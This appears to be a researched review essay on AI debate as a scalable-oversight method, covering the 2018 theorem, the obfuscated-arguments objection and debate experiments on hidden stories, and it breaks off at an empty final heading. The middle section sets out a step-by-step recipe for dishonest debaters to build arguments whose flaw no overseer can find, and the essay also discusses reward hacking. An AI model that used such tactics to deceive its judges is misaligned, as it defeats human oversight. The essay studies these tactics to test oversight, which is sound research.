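# Do AI debate experiments answer the obfuscated-arguments objection?

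## How AI debate works and how it is tested

In AI debate, two AI systems of equal ability argue over the answer to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Each system earns a reward for winning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger system.

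Methods such as debate are meant to address a weakness in how developers now train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they cannot, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Debate adds a second system that earns its reward by exposing what the rater would have missed.

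### The rules of the game

In the simplest version of the 2018 proposal, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, so neither gains by leaving the other's false statements unchallenged. Using one trained network to play both sides is an easy way to make the debaters equally able.

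AI debate relies on the assumption of Irving and his co-authors that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They thought experiments should determine whether this is true in any given setting. If it is, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had stopped after Alice's reply would have picked the wrong place with some confidence, so the exchange runs until one debater has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because dropping her line of argument concedes the debate. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead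 of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches, temperatures and the month of the year. This keeps the debate short even when the full case for the answer is enormous.

### One claim, followed down to something checkable

Long arguments need recursion, in which the debaters split a claim into subclaims, continue the debate on one of them, and repeat this until they reach a subclaim that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the counting of prime numbers. In a small version of their example, the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test a hundred of them. Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25.

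The rules require Alice to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is false. Bob has counted correctly and picks a false one, and Alice must then split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 0–49, 11 in 50–99 | 50–99 |
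| 50–99 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 88–93, 1 in 94–99 | 88–93 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 88–90, 1 in 91–93 | 91–93 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 91, none in 92–93 | 91 |

Alice now has to defend the statement that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 7 × 13 = 91, and Alice loses. The judge has settled a claim about a hundred numbers with six additions and one primality test, and doubling the range would add only one more round. If Alice had said 25 and split her count honestly, Bob would have had no false half to pick, and any choices he made would have led to a true claim about a single number.

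The judge sees only one path through the tree, which is a tiny part of it. That path is good evidence about the rest only because Bob, who gains from Alice's defeat, chose it and knew at every level which half contained the error. For numbers below 100, Bob can find the right half by counting. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. When n is 200, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which no real debater could carry out.

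Outside mathematics, a person usually has to judge the final claim in a debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that has written a quantitative social science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. Each subclaim is that a particular published study is sound and supports the assumption, and a person ends up judging one such claim.

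### What the 2018 theorem proves

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists generally treat such algorithms as practical. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the running time grows exponentially. Examples include playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves, and running a deterministic physical simulation for an exponential number of steps, as long as its state stays small.

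According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The proof rests on a match between rounds of debate and layers of logic. A polynomial-time judge who works alone can settle the problems in the class P. A judge who checks an answer that a single AI supplies reaches NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify once someone has found them. With two debaters, Alice wins if she has some statement x that the judge still accepts after every possible reply y from Bob. In symbols:

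∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge. Each further statement adds a "there exists" or a "for all" to the formula, and formulas with polynomially many of these quantifiers express exactly the problems in PSPACE.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, with unlimited computation, and that the judge is slow but never wrong. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, but it gave them hope that weak supervision need not limit what a system can learn to do honestly. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater with ordinary limits can often build a long argument whose flaw neither side can find. Theorists have since written protocols with proofs that cover debaters with limited computation.

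Those proofs, like the 2018 theorem, concern two properties. Completeness is the property that an honest debater can win when the claim is true. Soundness is the property that a dishonest debater cannot profit from a false claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give both an exact form. Let Alice defend the claim and Bob attack it:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and Alice plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
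- **Soundness:** if the claim is false and Bob plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. A fixed gap between them is enough, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. In the prime-counting game, c is 1 and s is 0 if the honest player can count. A protocol needs both completeness and soundness, because a judge could achieve perfect completeness by accepting every claim, or perfect soundness by rejecting every claim.

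### Debate in training and debate at question time

The 2018 proposal uses debate as a training method. A system plays the debate game against itself many times, with the verdicts as its reward, in the hope that it develops a habit of giving answers it could defend. When a user asks a question after training, the system states its answer, and Irving and colleagues saw no need to run the rest of the game.

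*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies debate training to a current language model. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class writes solutions to mathematics problems as Alice and criticises them as Bob. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Both sets of rewards are used to update the same network, while the judge is not trained.

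Debate can also be run when someone needs an answer, without any training. Researchers prompt two existing models to argue, show a judge the transcript, and count how often the judge is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used this method in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and described their results as a proxy for debate as a training method. That caution was justified, because the theory gives guarantees only for debaters that have finished learning from the judge's verdicts, and a model following a prompt has had no chance to discover which dishonest strategies win.

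Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose using both. In training, the debaters use what they have learned about human opinion to predict how a person would judge each step. People answer only the few questions the judge sends them, so the time they spend stays bounded. After training, the debate still runs on each new question but without human input, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

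A separate line of research uses "debate" to mean several models discussing a problem in turn and then taking a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats that work as distinct because the models have no judge to convince.

### What experimenters compare debate with

To tell whether a debate helped a judge, experimenters need to know how accurate the same judge would have been without it. The simplest comparison is to give the judge only the question and the candidate answers. If the experimenters have withheld a text from the judge, they can also measure the judge's accuracy after reading it, which gives a rough upper limit.

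The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it with human experts in the AI's place. Their consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge could ask questions. Each of the consultant's turns could be twice as long as a debater's, so that the judge read as much per round in either format. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge has one adviser who knows more than the judge and may be lying. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

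Consultancy and debate can each be assigned, meaning the experimenters tell the AI which answer to defend, or open, meaning the AI chooses. Assigning sides is convenient because the experimenters know in advance which debater is dishonest, but it departs from the original idea of debate, in which nobody has to lie and both debaters may defend the same answer.

Whether the consultant is assigned an answer or chooses one changes how hard the baseline is to beat. An assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer exactly half of the time. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let Gemini Pro 1.5 choose, it picked the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. They conceded that a consultant who is wrong half of the time is probably a weak baseline, and Elasky and colleagues add that a model may argue badly for an answer it would never have given. In the open debate of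 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it, whereas Elasky and colleagues let the second debater agree.

### Two ways to make a judge weaker

Debate is meant for judges who are less able than the systems they supervise, so experimenters have to create that gap. One way is to withhold information from the judge. In 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person across a range of subjects, so Irving and colleagues used debaters who knew more than the judge instead of debaters who reasoned better, by showing them something the judge did not see.

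"AI safety via debate" reports a test on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players, each a search program that looked ahead through possible moves, saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a small neural network that acted as the judge. They could choose the pixels but could not misreport them. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, it sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the dishonest player had to name a false digit at the start. Without that rule, the dishonest player could adapt, and the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

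Michael and colleagues applied the design to language. Their debaters had read a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long, but the judge had not. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software verified as genuine. The judge may reason as well as the debaters do but lacks facts about the story, which quotations can supply.

The other way is to choose a judge less able than the debaters and hide nothing from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate questions in mathematics, logic and science before weaker models such as GPT-3.5, which saw the same question as the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate before human non-experts and a range of other models that rank lower on public benchmarks. Debaters can't close this gap in ability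 by quoting text, because the judge already has all the text and still has to follow the reasoning. The gap is also harder to measure. Carro and colleagues rely on general benchmark scores, which they acknowledge are a limited measure.

Both methods control the gap between the judge and the debaters. Barnes and Christiano reported a different problem, in which the honest debater is no more able than the judge to find the flaw in an argument. Do the experiments that have favoured debate since 2023, and the newer protocols with proofs, answer that objection, or do they only deal with easier cases that it never covered, in which a capable debater can find the flaw?

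## The obfuscated-arguments objection and what a test of it needs

In the prime-counting game, Bob wins because he can count well enough to trace Alice's error. Suppose instead that the range is so large that both players know the exact total but can only estimate how many primes are in most parts of it. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, works through a version of this case.

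Suppose Alice claims a total that is eight too high. When she has to split it, she takes her best estimate for each half and raises both figures until they add up to her claim. Bob has only the same estimates, so he cannot tell which half is further out and picks one at random. Each pick leaves about half of the errors in the part he did not choose. If it takes 20 splits to reach a range small enough to count, there are about a million such ranges, and roughly eight of them contain an error. Bob's chance of ending at one of those eight is about 1 in 130,000.

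Alice's count is an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false answer with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Alice is therefore not hiding the flaw from Bob. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing a program change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer is fairly sure that it has bugs but cannot say where, and the programmer probably could not either.

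Irving and others had pointed out years before 2020 that debaters with limited computation might be unable to play optimally. Barnes and Christiano added an observation from debates between people in ordinary language: the dishonest side's obfuscated arguments were hard to tell from honest play.

### The physics debates

The OpenAI team used people in place of AI systems. Debaters who understood physics argued before judges who did not, mostly over questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems in fields from mechanics to relativity. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. The team wanted questions that the debaters could answer with confidence, that clever, attentive judges often got wrong, and that one simple argument would not settle. It dropped a question about slinkies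 because nobody on the project could explain the behavior that videos clearly showed. It also tried debates over a text that the judge could see only in short quotations, but preferred physics, partly because the judge then has to cope with unfamiliar concepts.

At first the debaters exchanged free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and the team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It would compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The team dropped this plan after finding that even very able and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, did not reach reliable verdicts. It then set a much higher standard that was also quicker to assess than a statistical comparison.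 Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and participants should feel that the dishonest side is at a fundamental disadvantage.

Finding good judges was also a problem because many online workers read carelessly. Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test that accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, which left careful readers who did not know the physics. In her August 2020 call for volunteers, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes gave such judges five minutes for the last round of a debate. She was looking for people who were good at physics and deception, believed that a dishonest strategy should win, and would try it against trained honest debaters.

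### The fixes that worked

Free-text debates failed because the dishonest debater could dodge awkward questions by pretending not to understand them or by answering with another question. The judge then lost track of which objections still stood. The team therefore gave debates a fixed structure. Under an early version of the rules, each side supports its position in each round with two to four short claims and objects to the other side's claims. The debate then recurses on one disputed objection, and the judge's verdict on the last and narrowest round decides the whole debate.

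The structure exposed a new weakness, because the dishonest debater could now exploit ambiguous words. In one debate about melting ice, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, and it does not. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the step being challenged.

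Cross-examination deals with this by saving a copy of each debater at the moment of each statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which step is under attack, so it must either settle on one meaning, which makes one of the steps false, or contradict itself. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters used substitutes, such as replaying an earlier round when an answer came as a surprise. Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In theory, it also extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

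Under another rule, a debater who wants to choose the next branch has to give up a small part of their score. The honest debater, who knows where the mistake is, can do this several times and regain the points when the debate reaches it. A dishonest debater who keeps giving up points never finds a mistake, because the honest argument has none. Barnes explained in an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP (2021) that this rule uses the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is.

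Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring so that debaters would not gain from overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to the debater whose probability was closer to the outcome, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored each debater by how strongly the outcome supports that debater's probability over the other's. On a logarithmic scale, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 if it is false, which is a loss on average.

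### The problem that remained

These rules help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Early on, Barnes found a case where the honest debater didn't know this, while she was playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step was at fault.

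Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on the judge finding the perpetual-motion argument more convincing, because debate is meant to work without the judge having to weigh two large arguments against each other in a field the judge does not understand.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, each as a tree of subquestions. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree held the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without checking every node. The same tactic appeared in free-text debates, but it mattered less there because the dishonest debater had many other ways to cause confusion.

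They did not measure how well the tactic works. Their report has no figure for how often judges fell for an obfuscated argument, how many attempts to build one succeeded, or how often a fresh opponent would have found the flaw. When a reader asked in the comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, the reply was "Not systematically." Barnes acknowledged the gap to Filan in April 2021, saying "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this." The team had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a person could become good at producing them with practice. She was pessimistic herself but did not think other people should necessarily be convinced.

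The 2020 evidence consists of worked examples assessed by the people who made them. It is enough to take the failure seriously, especially as the failure appeared while the team was trying to make debate work. But we can learn very little from it about how often the failure would occur, or whether it would occur outside physics.

### A recipe for an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano also gave a general method, which does not depend on physics. The dishonest debater proceeds as follows:

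1. Start from the answer to be defended, which may be true or false.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim has real content, so that anyone who assumes it when it is false can use it to support the answer.
4. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
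5. Assert the subclaim, and assert that it implies the answer.

The debater then defends whichever assertion the opponent attacks as the new answer. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false but useful assumptions that a false conclusion is easy to reach. The 50% in the second step matters because it makes the honest debater equally suspicious of both assertions.

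Formal logic shows exactly what happens. In logic, "B implies P" is false in only one case, when B is true and P is false. Suppose that a debater has to defend P, which both sides know to be false. The debater picks some claim B that both sides think is about 50% likely, and makes two assertions from which P would follow:

| P is false, and: | B implies P | (B implies P) implies P |
|---|---|---|
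| B is true | false | true |
| B is false | true | false |

Exactly one of the assertions is false, and which one depends only on B. An opponent who thinks of B as a coin toss has to guess which assertion is false.

The debater can defend either assertion in the same way, using a new claim C in place of B. If the assertion is true, both of its supports are true, and if it is false, exactly one is false. The argument therefore never acquires a second flaw, however far the debaters expand it. Barnes and Christiano start their version with a simpler pair, "A" and "A implies P", which also contains exactly one falsehood when P is false. That pair would not work at later steps, where the claim being defended may be true, because a false A would add a second error.

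After d splits there are 2ᵈ final statements, one of which is false. With 20 splits, there are 1,048,576 statements. If the honest debater guesses at every split, the debate reaches the false one about once in a million attempts. A judge who checks 1,000 statements at random finds it about 0.1% of the time, and would have to check about half a million for an even chance. If asked about any one of these statements, the honest debater can only reply that it is almost certainly true.

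The example assumes a steady supply of relevant claims that neither debater has any idea about. Barnes conceded in a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the recipe may not work for arbitrary claims.

### Why the RSA example is too easy

The 2020 post also uses the example of RSA-2048, a number with two very large prime factors that are extremely hard to find. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a primality test can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. The first step in the argument for trusting the test is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

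The dishonest debater asserts that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims look equally doubtful. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false. Anyone who could reliably tell which, for any X, could find the factors by narrowing the range step by step.

However, the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, claiming that one of its steps is wrong although nobody can say which. If the debaters expand both arguments, each debate ends at a small statement that one side calls true and the other calls very probably true. That statement is always true in the honest argument, and in the dishonest one it is false only in the rare case where the debate lands on a factor.

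Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake is then good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failure to find a factor is not evidence that none exists. The judge could refuse arguments of the factoring type. In 2025, Barnes attributed the difference to the debaters' understanding, since they have mathematical concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right but nothing comparable for finding factors.

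The objection depends on cases where the judge cannot see such a contrast. Barnes and Christiano noted that even in mathematics, people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### Why the judge cannot distrust every long argument

A judge who rejected every long argument would never fall for an obfuscated one. This would preserve soundness but sacrifice completeness, because the honest debater would lose whenever a true answer needs a long argument. Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always thought of the objection as a completeness problem, and had never denied that a judge could get soundness by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated. She was commenting on prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed to withstand obfuscated arguments (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). She thinks the protocol does not solve the original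 examples.

The judge has to tell two situations apart. In one, a debater defends a true answer with a complicated argument, and the opponent insists that the argument has a flaw but cannot point to one. In the other, the answer is false and the opponent is right about the flaw, but still cannot point to it. In both cases, the debaters disagree about how likely it is that the argument has a flaw, and every step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

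An argument's length doesn't show whether it is obfuscated, because the honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. They were also largely conjunctive, meaning that an argument holds only if all its steps hold. Barnes and Christiano published part of an honest argument tree that had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement in its final statements was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a statement about physics to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Small differences compound over many steps, so an argument with 30 independent steps has a 74% chance of holding if each step is 99% likely to be right, but a 29% chance if each is 96% likely.

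Barnes and Christiano considered another possible way for a judge to detect an obfuscated argument, by asking whether a debater's argument matches the debater's actual thinking. An obfuscated argument would not match, because it is not why anybody came to believe the answer. But honest experts often fail this test too. They reach their conclusions partly through intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson does not share, and in a debate they have to either justify these or make the whole argument without them.

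An expert may still sense that an argument is wrong. In Barnes's example, the dishonest debater breaks a mechanics problem down into forces, while the honest debater feels that an argument from the conservation of energy would be simpler and safer. That feeling comes from having worked through many problems, and the honest debater can't support it with a chain of reasoning. The dishonest debater can reply that in their experience, forces work better. The two could in principle debate their track records, with one claiming success on each half of all the problems they have ever seen and the other challenging one of the halves, but neither remembers the problems well enough. One reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious, but the judge would then face the same appeal to experience.

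The judge has even less basis for assessing an argument in a field further from everyday life. Barnes said she might notice a fishy argument in mechanics but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

### How much debate can still verify

The 2018 theorem and its extension to NEXP assume unlimited computation, which nobody expected real systems to have. The hope was that a trained model would represent enormous problems compactly, and that debate would let it unpack only the disputed part for the judge. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computation, people can essentially trust only what that debater can verify with its own computation.

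They put this in terms of complexity classes, saying that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the conclusions people can trust shrink from PSPACE to MA, which stands for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes a single proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Arthur may toss coins and has a small chance of error, so MA is much like NP with a randomized verifier. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is far larger than MA.

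An exchange beneath the post illustrates the difference. A reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's and point to any unsupported sentence. The reply was that this works if the whole argument is short enough to write down, but that it takes debate no further than MA. Debate was originally attractive because the argument could be exponentially large while the debate stayed short. Barnes and Christiano observed that, with enough computation to go through every step, the debaters can write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read them in full.

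Two types of argument remain trustworthy even when the debaters have to guess where the flaw is: those small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, and those robust enough that the conclusion can be false only if many of the steps are. If a false conclusion would require at least 1% of the steps to be false, 500 random checks would miss every false step at most about 0.7% of the time, whether the argument has ten thousand steps or ten billion. If an argument has a million steps and only one is false, 500 checks would miss it 99.95% of the time.

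Training relaxes the limit somewhat because the system plays the game many times, so a flaw that random choices expose only once in several thousand debates can still reduce the dishonest debater's reward. This is why Barnes and Christiano expected debate to verify arguments too large for a person to understand unaided, but only if those arguments are small relative to the computation used in training.

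They believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough. An expert can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable amount of time, a step-by-step argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

### Five conditions for a test

An obfuscated argument defeats debate only when five conditions hold, and an experiment that lacks any of them cannot show whether debate withstands the tactic. Four follow from Barnes and Christiano's reasoning. They could take the fifth for granted because they played the dishonest side themselves, but an experiment has to provide for it.

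1. A flaw neither side can find. Both debaters have good reason to think the answer wrong, and neither can say which step fails. If the honest debater can find the error in the time available, the debate resembles the small prime-counting game, in which nobody disputes that honesty wins. If only the dishonest debater knows where the error is, the experiment tests what happens when one debater is better informed than the other, whereas AI debate is meant for equals.

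2. An argument too large to check. The number of steps has to be large compared with what the judge and the debaters can examine, and a few false steps must be enough to bring the argument down. What counts as large depends on the budget. With five splits, the logic example has 32 final statements, and a patient judge could read them all.

3. Honest arguments that look alike. Some of the questions need true answers whose best available arguments are also long and conjunctive. Without them, a judge can reject every long argument at no cost and score perfectly. The experimenters also need to report verdicts on true and false claims separately, because if half of the claims are true, a judge who accepts every long argument scores the same 50% as one who rejects them all.

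4. No way to justify suspicion to the judge. The honest debater may have a strong hunch that the other side's argument is rotten, but cannot back it with anything the judge is able to check. Nor can the honest debater show that a flaw in their own argument would have come to light by now, as the defender of the primality test could. A decisive quotation from a text or a calculation that the judge can repeat would remove this condition.

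5. A debater able to use the strategy. People are not naturally good at building obfuscated arguments, and Barnes thought that it takes practice. The dishonest side therefore needs either training against a judge's verdicts for long enough to discover the tactic, or the recipe and the skill to follow it. Barnes's search for talented deceivers in 2020 had the same purpose, and she expected to recruit more of them or offer prizes for dishonest wins if the first volunteers exposed no weakness in the debate rules. If nobody on the dishonest side can mount the attack, a high score for the judge is no evidence that debate would survive it.

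The physics debates of 2020 met these conditions only in part, as far as the published account shows. The debaters knew the strategy, the honest arguments were long, and the judges could not follow an expert's hunches. It is uncertain whether an equally able opponent could have found the flaws, because the team did not systematically ask other experts to look for them. The arguments were also tiny compared with those in the logic example. An honest argument tree that has 30 nodes when less than half expanded has more than 60 in full. That is far too many for a judge to check in five minutes, but a physicist could perhaps check them in an afternoon.

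## Experiments in which debaters can quote a text hidden from the judge

Other researchers returned to hidden texts, which the OpenAI team had passed over in favor of physics, and their results from 2023 and 2024 revived interest in debate. Judges who had not read a story answered questions about it more accurately after two people, or two capable language models, debated the answer than after one adviser argued for an answer.

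### The stories and the questions

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The question writers read the whole passage before writing them. Other people then tried the questions, some with unlimited time and some with 45 seconds to look at the passage. Only about half of the questions could be answered under the time limit.

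For the debates, researchers used only questions that everyone with unlimited time had answered correctly and most people with 45 seconds had not. They kept two of each question's four options, the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had rated the best distractor. They used only public-domain science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, because judges were unlikely to know the plots and could not guess them from general knowledge.

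A debater could still invent events, since the judge cannot look anything up, but automatic checks on quotations limit this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters marked each quotation, and a program searched the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The judge saw which quotations matched and was told to trust only those.

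### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so one round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, asked the debaters questions, and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was the logarithm of the final probability on the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real beliefs and stopping once another round would teach them too little to justify the penalty.

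Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The experiment had no separate group of unaided judges, but in 91% of debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%, so unaided accuracy would have been close to 50%. Michael and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and showed the judge only 3.5% of the story.

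The evidence that debate beat consultancy here is fairly weak. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The team also added consultancy four months into a seven-month collection period, so the mix of participants differed between the formats. Adjusting for differences between judges raises that probability to 4.9%.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for humans. It was also unconvincing as a consultant when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right in 87% of those consultancies, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer.

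Michael and colleagues reviewed every mistaken verdict in debates and consultancies between people, about 25 in each format, and could assign more than one cause to each. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence. Judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the mistaken debates and stopped after a single round in 25%.

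### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues found the improvement with AI debaters that had not appeared with GPT-4 in 2023. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second copy of the model, without access to the story, picked the most persuasive version. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn for debaters and 300 for consultants.

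In the main test with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The team had chosen these judges from 30 candidates based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. The table compares the results with those from 2023.

| Debaters or consultant | Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
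|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The 48% for model judges also suggests that they did not remember the stories from their training data. Some researchers think a consultant who must lie half the time is too weak a baseline, but debate also raised accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with showing judges only the question, for both model and human judges. This comparison is rough for human judges because the 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.

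The human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read all 161 of these cases. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often even though the story contained a line that clearly proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence. As in 2023, judges went wrong mostly because they never saw the right passage.

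Another test by Khan and colleagues supports this explanation. Model judges became less accurate when they saw the arguments without the quotations. They were more accurate with only the quotations than with both, because the dishonest side could no longer explain the evidence away. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

Hiding the story also seems to have been necessary for debate to help. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate questions from MMLU, a broad set of exams, with the weaker model Claude 2 as judge. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone, and they suspected that it could not weigh the arguments well enough. Elasky and colleagues conclude from this line of research that some of debate's advantage comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

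### Why earlier debates over the same dataset did not help

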